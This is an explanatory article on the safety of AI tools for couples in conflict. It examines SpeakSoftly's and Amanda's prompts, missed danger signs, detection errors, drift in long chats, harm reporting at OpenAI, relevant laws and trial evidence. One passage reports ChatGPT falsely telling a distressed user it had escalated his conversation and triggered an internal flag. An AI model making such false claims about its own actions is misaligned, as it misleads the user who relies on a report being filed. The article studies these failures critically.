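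Chan and colleagues also say they used chain-of-thought prompting, which usually means having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. But they prompt the model to classify the message internally and output only the result. Unless the model had a separate reasoning mode switched on, which they don't mention, it couldn't write out its reasoning before classifying a difficult message.

The server limits the model to the latest 20 messages only when a user requests an analysis with the robot icon. The prompt for this analysis also tells the model to use only the most recent topic, but the model may not comply. The message limit is the stronger constraint because the model can't bring up an older quarrel that it never received. The interception prompts mention only the message that the user is about to send, so the model can look for aggression in that message but not for escalation.

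Some of the instructions conflict. The analysis must uncover all of the partner's needs "as comprehensively and carefully as possible" in under 400 characters, or about 70 words in English. Chan and colleagues describe the Neutral Guide as robotic and emotionally distant, yet its interception prompt specifies a "professional, concise, and empathetic tone". The neutral and empathetic advice they compared may therefore have differed less in tone than they intended.

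### Amanda's instructions

Amanda's prompt casts the model as a psychotherapist who reflects what the client has said, offers validation and empathy, and doesn't overinterpret. Vowels and colleagues added more specific rules:

- Ask only one question at a time, and keep answers fairly short.
- Give no advice until there have been at least ten exchanges.
- Continue for at least 20 exchanges, and leave suggestions until near the end.
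- Don't ask for identifying details such as names, addresses or employers.
- If the user gives no context, assume nothing and ask.

SpeakSoftly's prompts mainly limit how often the model intervenes. Amanda's prompts limit how soon it gives advice, which is a sensible precaution against hasty judgments because after ten exchanges a user will have described the problem in much more detail, although still from one side.

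In an emergency, the same delay could be dangerous. Suppose Lena is afraid of her partner, Marcus, and begins a conversation with "He's outside and he's furious. What should I do?" The prompt, taken literally, requires ten exchanges before the model gives any advice. GPT-4o might well tell her to call the police at once, but her safety would then depend on the model not following its instructions. One more sentence in the prompt could allow immediate advice when a user is in danger.

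### What neither prompt covers

Neither tool's prompts contain instructions on threats, abuse or self-harm. SpeakSoftly classifies each message as either badly worded or normal, so it has no category for them.

Suppose Marcus writes, "If you leave me, I'll kill myself." The message contains no judgement, label, command or accusation. Under a literal reading of the prompts, he is sharing his own negative emotions, so the program should only deliver the message. The model might detect the danger anyway, but the prompts allow it to respond only by teaching Nonviolent Communication and polishing the sentence, even though Marcus may be suicidal.

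The prompts' examples of normal messages include "I'm not going away, I just want to stick with you." This is affectionate between most partners, but if Marcus sends it after Lena has asked him to stay with his brother for a week, he is refusing to leave her alone.

Threats against the partner are a harder problem, because politer wording can make them more dangerous. Suppose Marcus types to Lena, "Tell your sister about this and you'll regret it." The program might hold the message and suggest, "I feel exposed when you talk to your sister about us. Could we keep this private?" Lena would receive a polite request that still cuts her off from her sister, without the warning in the original.

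A third category for danger would help. When the model chose it, the program would stop coaching. It would show a crisis line to a sender who mentioned suicide, and it would never offer to reword a threat. This would need changes to both the prompt and the interface, since the category would have no effect unless the software responded to it. The model would also flag some harmless messages, because people say "I could kill you" over trivial things.

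### Reading insults without refusing them

Chan and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite partly for its speed and partly for its adjustable safety filters. SpeakSoftly has to process insults, so a filter that rejected hostile text would disable the program just when a couple needed it.

According to Google's *Safety settings*, these filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to get around the filters. For each category, the developer can block text that has a high, medium or low probability of being unsafe, or switch the filter off. When a filter blocks something, the developer's program receives an error instead of an answer. In SpeakSoftly, that would leave an angry message unclassified, and the program would have to deliver it unchecked or hold it without being able to explain why.

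The adjustable filters are now off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Chan and colleagues don't report which settings they used. Developers can't turn off some protections, but Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* gives child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples, which have little to do with a man threatening his girlfriend. With the harassment filter off, only the model's training and the prompt are left to handle such a threat, and the prompt doesn't mention it.

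Switching the filter on wouldn't solve this, because the filters score text by how likely it is to be unsafe, not by how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher score than "The robot slashed me up." A quiet threat could likewise pass while the filter blocked an obscene joke. A filter also can't offer Lena a phone number. Choosing a model that would read hostile messages was therefore the right decision, but it left a gap that a separate check for danger could have filled.

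### How well Amanda followed its prompt

Vowels and colleagues reviewed all 130 conversations with Amanda and found that it never asked for identifying information. This is a good result, but they didn't test a version of Amanda without the instruction, so we can't tell whether the instruction was responsible. Amanda might not have asked anyway, since a model discussing a marriage has little reason to ask for details such as an employer's name. Although the transcripts contained no such details, the researchers did not publish them because they considered them potentially sensitive and identifying.

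Amanda's conversations averaged 27 exchanges and ranged from 7 to 83. At least one ended far short of the prompt's minimum of 20, perhaps because the user had nothing more to say. Vowels and colleagues don't report when Amanda first gave advice, so readers can't tell whether it followed the ten-exchange rule, which is the most relevant to inappropriate advice. Software could enforce that rule far more reliably than a prompt by counting exchanges and adding permission to give advice only after the tenth.

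Following its prompt closely also had a drawback for Amanda. The coders gave it full marks for empathy and therapeutic questioning in every conversation. But some users found it robotic because its replies kept following a formula of reflection, validation and a question, which is almost exactly what the prompt specifies.

Amanda did much worse on safety. The coders found three conversations in which it should have explored a possible concern:

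- One participant described severe anxiety and low self-esteem. Amanda didn't address safety.
- Another wrote that they "feel like just giving up". Amanda didn't address this either.
- A third said she was sad and cried a lot. Amanda explored ways of coping and suggested therapy.

"Giving up" may have referred to the relationship rather than life, but a therapist would have asked which was meant. Vowels and colleagues say their screening meant no participant was in danger, but Amanda had no information about the screening, so it should still have checked.

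Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate, since one success in three is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The two failures do show that a warm, attentive chatbot can overlook a worrying remark. Amanda may have done what its prompt mentioned and neglected what the prompt left out, but difficulty could also explain the difference, because noticing a vague sign of danger is much harder than not asking for an address.

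SpeakSoftly's compliance is even less certain. Chan and colleagues write that language models can identify verbal aggression effectively, but they publish no accuracy figures for their detector and don't say how many messages it held back. Because they stored the chats, they could still measure its accuracy by having two people independently label a few hundred messages as aggressive or harmless, then comparing those labels with the model's decisions.

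### What detection errors cost

A detector's sensitivity is the share of aggressive messages it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless messages it lets through.

Suppose Ruth and Owen send 100 messages during a quarrel, and 10 are aggressive. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 9 of those 10, but also 9 of the 90 harmless messages. It classifies 90 of the 100 messages correctly, but half of the 18 pop-ups it triggers are wrong.

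The result depends heavily on how common aggression is. The table applies the same arithmetic to 1,000 messages from quarrels where 10% are aggressive and 1,000 from everyday chat where 2% are. All the figures are invented.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Pop-ups that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrels | 90% | 90% | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
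| Quarrels | 70% | 99% | 70 | 30 | 9 | 89% |
| Everyday chat | 90% | 90% | 18 | 2 | 98 | 16% |
| Everyday chat | 70% | 99% | 14 | 6 | 10 | 58% |

Telling the model to treat most messages as normal should make it more like the detector with 99% specificity, which misses more attacks but rarely interrupts without cause. The table also shows that the less a couple fights, the larger the share of pop-ups that will be mistaken. This is a problem for building SpeakSoftly into an ordinary messaging app, as its designers suggest.

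A false alarm occurs when the program flags a fair complaint as aggressive. If Ruth writes, "You said you'd pay the rent and you didn't," and the program flags it, she may drop a complaint that Owen needed to hear. She may also stop trusting the program and ignore its next warning, even though that one could be right. Someone who already doubts her own judgement, as Lena might, could take a false alarm as proof that she is the abusive one.

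When the detector misses an insult, Owen's message reaches Ruth as it would in any other app. She is hurt, but usually no worse off than without the program, unless Owen has come to treat the absence of a pop-up as approval. So for ordinary insults, false alarms are probably more serious than misses, and minimum necessary intervention is a reasonable rule.

Unlike with rudeness, missing a sign of danger is worse than raising a false alarm. A missed suicide threat could lead to a death, while an unnecessary question about safety takes a few seconds. A tool should therefore check for rudeness and danger separately, with a higher threshold for intervening over rudeness.

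The same instructions can also produce very different results in different models. For example, Prama and colleagues found that four models disagreed about how many posts described abuse. A designer who switches to a newer model therefore needs to measure error rates again, even if the prompt stays the same.

### Long emotional conversations

Models tend to follow instructions less well as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations with instructions about style and format, such as avoiding pronouns. With one instruction, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. With three instructions from the start it fell by 38%, and when the user added them one at a time it fell by 63%.

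The best model tested was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a later relative of the model in SpeakSoftly. It lost no more than 12% with a single instruction, but it lost 25% with three instructions from the start and 40% when the instructions accumulated.

When the simulated user replaced an old instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to its original level. This suggests that a fresh reminder can restore compliance, though Canaverde and colleagues found that it often declined faster afterwards. SpeakSoftly's designers chose single-turn requests for privacy, but these also help with compliance because the model gets the full instructions each time. Amanda's prompt stays at the top of a growing conversation, so by the 83rd exchange the prompt is far from the newest message.

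Users can also weaken an instruction's effect by contradicting it. *IHDec* (2026) examines conflicts between a user's messages and the developer's instructions. Models followed the developer's instructions least reliably in multi-turn conversations where the user had contradicted them twice. Ruth might do this unintentionally by repeatedly asking a chatbot instructed to stay neutral to admit that Owen is wrong.

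Emotional subjects may add to the problem. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far the internal activity of the model Qwen 3 32B moved from the pattern of a typical assistant during simulated conversations. It stayed close when the model helped with coding or writing but drifted away when users worked through emotional problems. This drift doesn't establish that the model's advice got worse. In *EmoHarbor* (2026), which simulated people seeking emotional support, replies from the model Doubao-Pro became more repetitive as conversations continued. Some SpeakSoftly participants also complained about this.

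In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play 50 invented psychiatric patients who pressed three models for reassurance over as many as 20 turns. The models crossed a safety boundary in 87% of the conversations, on average at about the ninth turn. When the simulated patients adapted their pressure to the model's previous answer, the rate was similar (88%), but the first violation came at about turn five. Around half of the violations were absolute promises, such as telling a patient they would definitely be fine. Others included acting as a professional or encouraging dependence.

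Those percentages don't estimate how often such failures happen to real people, because the researchers designed the patients to push the models over a boundary and had another model judge whether they succeeded. They also describe no system prompt telling the tested models to respect these boundaries, so the results reflect the models' default behaviour more than disobedience. The experiment is still relevant to couples because a worried partner seeks the same kind of promise with questions like "He'll come back, won't he?", which are hard to answer honestly for the tenth time.

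None of these studies tested a conflict tool's prompt on real couples. They all recommend that designers test whole conversations, because a model that answers a single message well may still answer badly later in a long conversation.

### Taking work out of the prompt

Designers naturally respond to a failure by adding another rule, but every new rule competes with the existing ones for the model's attention. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) gives this as one reason not to put a whole therapeutic method into one prompt. The other reason is that a model told both to validate users and to challenge them tends to validate them.

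Their chatbot, overit, helps people recover from a break-up by questioning painful beliefs, such as "I'll never find love again". It divides the work as follows:

- The conversation has four phases, and the model sees detailed instructions only for the current one.
- A second request to the same model reviews the last three exchanges and checks whether the user has reached certain milestones, such as considering another interpretation.
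- Ordinary code decides when to change phase and ends the session after at most 18 turns. It won't go beyond the second phase until the review has found a core belief to work on.

In a trial by Menzel and colleagues, people who used overit became less distressed than people who received no chatbot. The trial didn't compare overit with a single-prompt version, so it can't show whether using more than one prompt helped.

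*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) defines ten therapist moves, such as asking a question, challenging a belief or planning a next step, and compares how often models and human clinicians made each one. The models asked questions far more often than the clinicians did. Describing the ten moves in the system prompt made little difference. But when the models had to select a move by calling a software function before replying, the average gap between their behaviour and the clinicians' fell by about half.

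The result suggests a practical improvement for SpeakSoftly, although resembling a clinician isn't the same as giving good help, and the sessions weren't couple therapy. SpeakSoftly could require the model to choose one of three functions before writing anything: deliver the message, suggest a rewording or signal danger. The code would then control what each choice allowed and count the choices.

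Vowels and colleagues propose something similar for Amanda, an "AI supervisor" that checks only for risk and takes over the conversation when it finds any. The review step in overit shows that a second check is feasible, although it measures progress rather than danger. Few conversations involve danger, so most of a supervisor's alarms would probably be false, as most pop-ups are in everyday chat. The supervisor should therefore first ask the user privately whether they feel safe, and take over only if the answer gives it reason to.

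## Reporting and monitoring harm

Even a good check for danger will miss some cases, so the operator (the company or research team that runs the tool) needs ways to find out when the tool has done harm. Reporting means that someone, such as the user, the user's partner or a worried friend, tells the operator about the harm. Monitoring means that the operator has software or staff examine conversations for signs of harm.

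Neither reporting nor monitoring prevents the first harm, because both respond to something that has already happened. If SpeakSoftly turns Marcus's threat into a polite request and Lena reports it, her report can only help with his next threat or with the next couple. Monitoring can work earlier when people write down what they are planning, since the operator may read a threat before anyone acts on it, but by then the tool may have been helping Marcus for weeks.

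### A chain of four steps

For a report or a flag to help anyone, four things have to happen:

1. Somebody, or some software, notices the harm.
2. The operator gets to know of it, because a person discloses it or because it appears in text the operator can see.
3. Someone reads the information while there is still time to act.
4. That person does something useful about it.

If each of the four steps succeeds in 80% of the cases that reach it, the whole chain works in only 41% of cases. If disclosure instead succeeds in 30% of cases and the other three steps in 90%, the chain works in 22%. Perfecting those three steps would raise that only to 30%, while doubling the disclosure rate would raise it to 44%. These figures are invented, but they show why an operator should find its weakest step before hiring more reviewers.

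Disclosure is probably the weakest step in reporting harm in abusive relationships, because many people mention violence only when asked about specific acts. An operator that waits for people to report violence will therefore miss many of them.

### What SpeakSoftly's couples had to report

During the four weeks of real conflicts, Chan and colleagues required participants to report to a researcher immediately after using the program in a quarrel, and to complete a questionnaire the same day. The researchers wanted to monitor participants' psychological state and record each conflict before participants forgot it. They also interviewed participants after their third report.

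Prompt reporting is a strength because a researcher could have responded the same evening. The interviews were also individual, and one question asked about positive or negative effects on the participant, the partner and the relationship, which gave people an easy opening to mention harm.

The questionnaire was less suitable for finding this harm. Chan and colleagues do not list fear or distress among the subjects of its 18 items. Lena could truthfully answer that Marcus had been more polite than usual and still be afraid to go home.

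Chan and colleagues write that the reports let them "continuously monitor psychological states". "Continuously" is an overstatement, since someone who used the program for three quarrels in four weeks gave three reports. The researchers also had the chats on their own server, but they don't describe anyone reading them for signs of danger during the study. By the definitions used here, the safeguard was reporting, with little monitoring.

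It could have missed harm in several ways:

- **Quarrels outside the program.** The duty to report applied to conflicts in SpeakSoftly, and couples could take their most sensitive ones elsewhere. The quarrels most likely to do damage were therefore the least likely to produce a report.
- **Delayed harm.** On Tuesday, Lena writes in the chat that she misses having her own flat. Marcus replies kindly, and that evening she gives the conversation good ratings. On Saturday he takes her keys, and no questionnaire is due.
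- **Fear of the partner.** Marcus knows that Lena has to report after every quarrel, and he may be in the room when she does. An immediate report is the most accurate kind, but for a couple who live together it may also be the least private.
- **People who stopped early.** The interview came after the third report, so someone who gave up after one terrible quarrel may never have reached it. The scheduling conflicts behind three couples' withdrawal were probably real, but people also give that reason when they'd rather not explain.

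The researchers could have fixed much of this by contacting every participant separately once a week, whether or not they had used the program, and again a month after the study. They could have asked whether anything said in the chat had later caused trouble, and whether the participant had felt afraid. Since everyone would have received the same questions on the same days, Marcus couldn't have inferred from a message to Lena that she had complained. With so few couples, this would have taken a few hours.

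### Deciding when to stop

A stopping rule sets out in advance the conditions for ending a couple's participation or the whole study. Chan and colleagues mention that they never needed to end their study, but their risk plan gives no criteria for doing so. Without criteria, a researcher who receives an alarming report has to decide on the spot, knowing that every lost couple weakens the results. Readers also can't tell how serious a report would have had to be to justify stopping.

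A reasonable rule would suspend a couple's participation as soon as either partner reported a threat, physical aggression or fear of the other. A researcher would then speak to each partner alone. The rule might suspend some couples over a misunderstanding, but that would be a minor drawback.

Ending a couple's participation also has to be safe for the person who reported. If the study ends for Marcus the morning after Lena's call, he'll guess why. The consent form could say that the researchers may end anyone's participation at any time without giving a reason, and the researchers could sometimes do so for ordinary reasons such as missing data.

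### Reporting harm to a chatbot company

Users of consumer chatbots have no researcher to contact if something goes wrong. Most of these chatbots have feedback buttons, which are quick to use but mainly record whether the user liked an answer. A partner who isn't in the conversation can't use them.

Some people try to report harm through the conversation itself. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whoَ became convinced over nearly a month of talking to ChatGPT that he had to save the world. When Brooks realised what had happened and tried to alert OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely told him that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for review and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical internal flag. A conflict tool should have a working report button controlled by ordinary code, and the model should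 direct people to it instead of claiming to file reports.

A report of harm can also come from somebody who doesn't use the tool. In Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe alleges that after she ended a relationship, her ex-boyfriend had GPT-4o write dozens of psychological reports on her. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. In August 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. The next day, a human reviewer decided that this was a mistake, and OpenAI restored the account.

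Doe wrote to OpenAI that November, identifying him as her stalker. According to the complaint, the company called her notice "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action, then did nothing. Her sworn declaration (Doe, 2026) includes the notice and OpenAI's reply as exhibits. She also states that he sent the reports to her friends, family and colleagues. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony charges over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

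These are one side's allegations, and Doe had no direct access to his chat logs, so she is inferring part of what happened inside the company. If her account is right, the first three steps worked and the last one failed twice. The case would also be a reason not to assume that human review is always the safer stage, because the software made the cautious decision and a person reversed it.

### Flags and reviewers at OpenAI

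OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the usual process. Automated systems scan what users write and do for signs of violence or other violations. Trained staff then read a flagged conversation in context, including the user's earlier behaviour, and can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for closer investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. A risk can meet this standard even if the user has not named all three of a target, a method and a time. Banned users can appeal.

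ChatGPT refers people at risk of suicide to the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and findahelpline.com elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. OpenAI said in the post that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

Referral is inexpensive, immediate and available at any hour. But it only gives the user a phone number, and the company can't see whether they called. A suicide line is also the wrong service for a woman whose boyfriend has threatened her. A conflict tool should offer domestic abuse services first, but OpenAI's account of its violence safeguards doesn't mention them.

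Software has to do the first reading because so many people are involved. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.15% of users express suicidal intent in a given week. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that was at least 1.2 million people. Spending five minutes on each would take staff 100,000 hours a week, which is the work of about 2,500 full-time reviewers. Threats against others are a separate category and may be much rarer, but each needs more than five minutes.

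OpenAI describes the group that reviews plans to harm others as "a small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* calls it "a tiny group" that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. OpenAI's 2026 account doesn't give the team's size or the time between a flag and a review, so outsiders can't check how long reviews take. A review within an hour could prevent one partner from assaulting the other, but a review a week later might only help document the assault.

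The company also has to look for the right harms. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at one time looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. Coercive control would be easy to overlook in the same way, because it can occur without any message that looks violent.

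OpenAI has since given ChatGPT safety summaries, which carry relevant warning signs forward from earlier exchanges. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* reports that, in tests, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. This is the right direction for conflict tools, because a pattern of control shows up over months. A reviewer's delay also matters less if the model responds well immediately. However, the percentages don't show how many unsafe answers remained, and an inaccurate summary could itself cause trouble if it recorded Lena as the one making threats.

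Police referrals are the most visible result of this work. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not disclose which countries were involved, how many cases concerned threats to a specific person, or how many led to charges. There is also no earlier figure for comparison. The total does not show whether OpenAI catches most credible threats or hardly any.

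In one case that OpenAI cites, a Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed the Brazilian authorities. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was then banned from approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The objection is fair because the replies could show whether he was planning a crime, writing fiction or following the model's suggestions. Operators that refer a case should hand over both sides of the conversation.

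OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not committed to particular statistics. The most useful statistics for couples would be the number of flagged threats against current or former partners and how long it took for somebody to read them.

### A threat against a partner

Suppose Marcus, alone with a chatbot, writes that if Lena leaves he'll make sure she regrets it, and asks how to find out where she is staying. The software flags the conversation, and a reviewer reads it an hour later. Every available response could help but could also go wrong.

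| Response | How it could help | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse his request and suggest a service for violent men | He might call it | Lena learns nothing |
| Ban his account | The tool stops helping him | He blames Lena, or opens another chatbot |
| Warn Lena | She can make a plan | The company may not know who she is, and he may read her phone |
| Tell the police | They may be able to protect her | He may only have been venting, or a visit may provoke him |

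The case for keeping Marcus's confidence is stronger than it looks, because some men who write such things are frightened of what they might do and want to be talked out of it. If they learn that the operator reports angry messages to the police, they will stop writing them, and the operator will lose both the warning and the chance to help.

But Lena never agreed to that confidentiality, and she is the one in danger. Psychotherapists have long had to balance confidentiality against protecting others. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The same principle suits conflict tools. They should keep anger private but alert a reviewer trained in domestic violence when a user states an intention to hurt someone,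 especially if the user also tries to locate that person. If the reviewer finds the threat credible and imminent, the operator should call the police.

Lena's own disclosures need the opposite treatment. If she writes that Marcus has threatened to kill her, her message contains the same words as his threat and may trigger the same flag. She may have good reasons not to want the police involved. Unless someone's life is in immediate danger, the operator should offer her a specialist service and let her decide whether to contact them.

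SpeakSoftly complicates reporting because it holds messages before sending them. Marcus could type a death threat, see the pop-up and delete the message. Lena would never learn of the threat, although the program had processed it. Deleting held messages immediately is best for privacy, but it would destroy the only evidence. A designer could have each message checked for danger first, keep the dangerous ones for a trained reviewer and delete the rest. A court could demand any messages that were kept.

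People accept this kind of reading more easily if it has a clear limit. According to leaked documents described in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), people have been reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and some prompts contained sensitive personal details. Reading a chat to stop an assault is a different intrusion from reading one to improve a product, and a conflict tool should ask for separate permission for the latter. Before the first message, it should also explain who may read a conversation and under what circumstances. Some users will share less as a result, but they will know what they are agreeing to.

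### Coaching, therapy and the law

In August 2025, Illinois became the first US state to regulate AI specifically in professional mental health services, according to Baker Botts' *Illinois enacts first in the nation guardrails on AI therapy*. The law mainly distinguishes therapy from everything else. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* is meant to protect people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Its central rule, which was already in Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025) as introduced, is that nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and keeping records.

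The Act counts a service as therapy if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or improve somebody's mental or behavioural health. It exempts self-help material that isn't presented as therapy. Calling a product "coaching" therefore helps a company but doesn't by itself exempt the product, because the ban covers providing therapy as well as advertising it. An app that teaches couples to take turns speaking looks like education, while one that treats a user's panic about being abandoned looks like therapy.

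California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, whether or not a company calls its product therapy. These are systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must have a published protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many such referrals they made.

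The table applies both laws to four products. These are readings of the definitions, and a court or regulator could disagree.

| Product | Illinois ban on AI therapy | California duties for companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot sold as an AI couples therapist | Yes | Probably, if it builds a continuing relationship with the user |
| A relationship coach that teaches communication exercises | Probably not | Only if it also acts as a companion |
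| A relationship coach that remembers users and works on their anxiety | Quite possibly | Probably |
| A message checker such as SpeakSoftly | Probably not | Probably not |

Amanda would be in the first row if its designers offered it to the public as a relationship therapist. It would be hard to argue that it was only a coach, because its prompt gives the model the role of a psychotherapist.

Neither law requires an operator to look for threats against a partner. A coaching app could comply with both and still have no plan for what to do if Marcus asks where Lena is staying. The duty in *Tarasoff* applies to psychotherapists, so a company that sells coaching may not have the same duty, and its users can't count on it to act as a therapist would. Doe's lawsuit could change that in California. She is asking the court to make OpenAI act on credible threats and warn the people identified as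 targets in its own records.

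## What the trials show about safety

Reports and flags reveal harm only after people have started using a tool. Researchers running a trial can look for harm earlier and compare it with what happens to similar people who don't have the tool. Three claims about a conflict tool are easy to run together, although each needs its own evidence:

- The tool helps. To show this, researchers have to compare its users with similar people who did something else or nothing.
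- The tool does little harm. This requires a count of harmful events among enough people to make a low number meaningful.
- The safeguards are the reason it does little harm. To show this, researchers have to compare the tool with and without a safeguard.

A trial can show that a tool helps couples on average without showing that it is safe or that its safeguards work. A tool that improved 90 relationships and put 10 people in danger could still have an excellent average result. A study of contented couples arguing about chores would probably find little harm even if none of the safeguards worked.

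### The Amanda trial

The strongest trial of a conflict tool so far tested Amanda, a relationship chatbot that runs on GPT-4o. Vowels and colleagues ran it in July 2024 with participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All participants had a partner and a specific problem they wanted to address. Software randomly assigned each person to one session with Amanda or to a writing exercise of about the same length, up to half an hour.

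The writers first described only the facts of a recent disagreement. They then considered how a neutral person who wanted the best for everyone would see it, what would make that view hard to hold during a quarrel, and how they might manage to hold it over the next two weeks. Both groups answered the same questionnaires before the session, right after it and two weeks later.

The analysis covers 258 people, 130 with Amanda and 128 with the writing exercise, and 240 of them answered again after two weeks. Both groups improved on 13 of 14 outcomes, including satisfaction with the relationship, communication and well-being. The exception was confidence in the relationship's future, which was already close to the top of the scale. The gains were modest and nearly the same in both groups. For example, on a seven-point scale, distress about the problem fell by 0.72 points with Amanda and 0.68 with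 the writing exercise.

The two groups changed differently on only one outcome. Right after the session, Amanda's users reported less of a pattern in which their partner pushes to discuss a problem and they withdraw. Two weeks later, the groups no longer differed significantly. With 14 independent outcomes, chance alone would produce at least one such difference about half the time.

It is also odd that this pattern could change within half an hour, since few people can have spoken to their partner in that time. Both groups also rated their communication about the problem almost half a point higher at the end of the session than at the start. These immediate gains must mostly reflect a new view of the relationship rather than a change in how the couple talk. That new view may be valuable, but the answers after two weeks are better evidence of whether couples talk differently.

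The similar results don't prove that Amanda and the writing exercise work equally well, because a trial can miss a real difference. Vowels and colleagues planned their trial to detect a "small" effect, but the value they give is between medium and large on the scale they use. Either the word or the value is probably a mistake, so it is unclear how small a difference the trial could have detected.

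### Improvement without treatment

The Amanda trial compared Amanda with a writing exercise and had no group that did neither. This is the main obstacle to concluding that Amanda helps, because people who volunteer a problem may be at a low point, and some problems ease within two weeks anyway. People may also give more hopeful answers after a session because they expect it to have worked. Earlier research supported the writing exercise, which made it a sensible comparison, but that research doesn't show how much the exercise helped these participants.

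A later trial of overit, the break-up chatbot, suggests how much a no-treatment group can matter. Menzel and colleagues randomly assigned 254 people to a session with overit or to questionnaires only, and measured their distress on a scale from 16 to 64.

| Average fall in distress | With overit | Questionnaires only |
|---|---|---|
| After 7 days | 9.23 points | 3.68 points |
| After about a month | 9.84 points | 7.26 points |

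After a month, people who had only filled in questionnaires had improved about three-quarters as much as overit's users. Without this comparison group, a reader might have credited the chatbot with the whole 9.84-point improvement. People probably recover from a break-up with time more reliably than couples who still live together settle a dispute, so the same fraction won't apply to Amanda. But some of the improvement among Amanda's users would probably have happened without it.

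### Who is missing from the results

The Amanda study began with 319 people, but Vowels and colleagues excluded 61 from the analysis. Some didn't meet the entry criteria or didn't finish the survey, and others couldn't open the chatbot or stopped talking to it partway through. The researchers acknowledge that analysing only people who finished may exaggerate the benefit.

The problem is worse for safety. Researchers most need to hear from people who close the chat in tears after ten minutes, and an analysis of completers alone would drop them. In ordinary use, completers can be a tiny minority. Erdem and colleagues cite a completion rate of 6% for web-based relationship programmes without a human coach. The usual remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they finished.

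The people who remained were also unlikely to come to harm, because the researchers had already screened out volunteers who reported abuse or suicidal thoughts. Average satisfaction among the rest was well above the level that indicates serious distress, and they had joined a paid study rather than sought help. Excluding people at risk was right, but we can learn little from the results about what happens when such people open a chatbot that doesn't screen them.

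No one questioned the participants' partners. Ruth's questionnaire could look the same whether she feels better because Amanda has helped her understand Owen or because she has decided that everything is his fault. In the second case, the trial would record an improvement even though Owen may be having a miserable fortnight.

Averages can also hide harm to some participants. If 80 out of 100 people improve by one point and 20 get worse by two, the group's average still rises by 0.4 points. Vowels and colleagues report averages and the spread of scores, which don't show how many people got worse.

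An adverse event is a harmful occurrence during use of a tool, whether or not the tool caused it. Researchers count such events in every group of a trial because some would happen without the tool, and only the difference between groups can be attributed to it. The Amanda paper contains no such count. It does report a check of the transcripts for remarks that Amanda should have explored, but this tests the chatbot's replies and doesn't show what happened at home afterwards.

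### Newer models, different questions

GPT-4o is now an old model, so the Amanda trial is weak evidence about current chatbots. Newer models may be better at noticing danger, but they may also be more persuasive when they are wrong. In August 2026, Erdem and colleagues still described research on AI for relationship therapy as being in its infancy, with the Amanda trial as a noteworthy exception.

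More recent experiments have used newer models and, in some cases, better comparisons. Chan and colleagues tested SpeakSoftly in 2025 on couples in conflict and included arguments without any intervention, but their statistical results come from 31 people's ratings straight after simulated arguments. Three other experiments did not study couples in conflict:

- Hale and Gratch had a GPT-5 mediator and included disputes with no mediator, which is the comparison that the Amanda trial lacks. However, the dispute was a role-play about a basketball jersey, and GPT-4o played the buyer, so only one side had feelings to hurt.
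- Jiang and colleagues randomised whole couples, 12 to each of three versions of their Telegram chatbot. They had excluded conflict as a topic, and by their own calculation a study of that size could reliably detect only large effects.
- Menzel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their participants' relationships had already ended.

The best design for a new Amanda trial comes from mental health research. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ordinary ChatGPT or to assessments only. Researchers could use the same three groups to test whether Amanda's users improve more than people who only complete assessments, and whether its special instructions add anything to the general chatbot that most people would otherwise use.

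### What "no reported distress" can rule out

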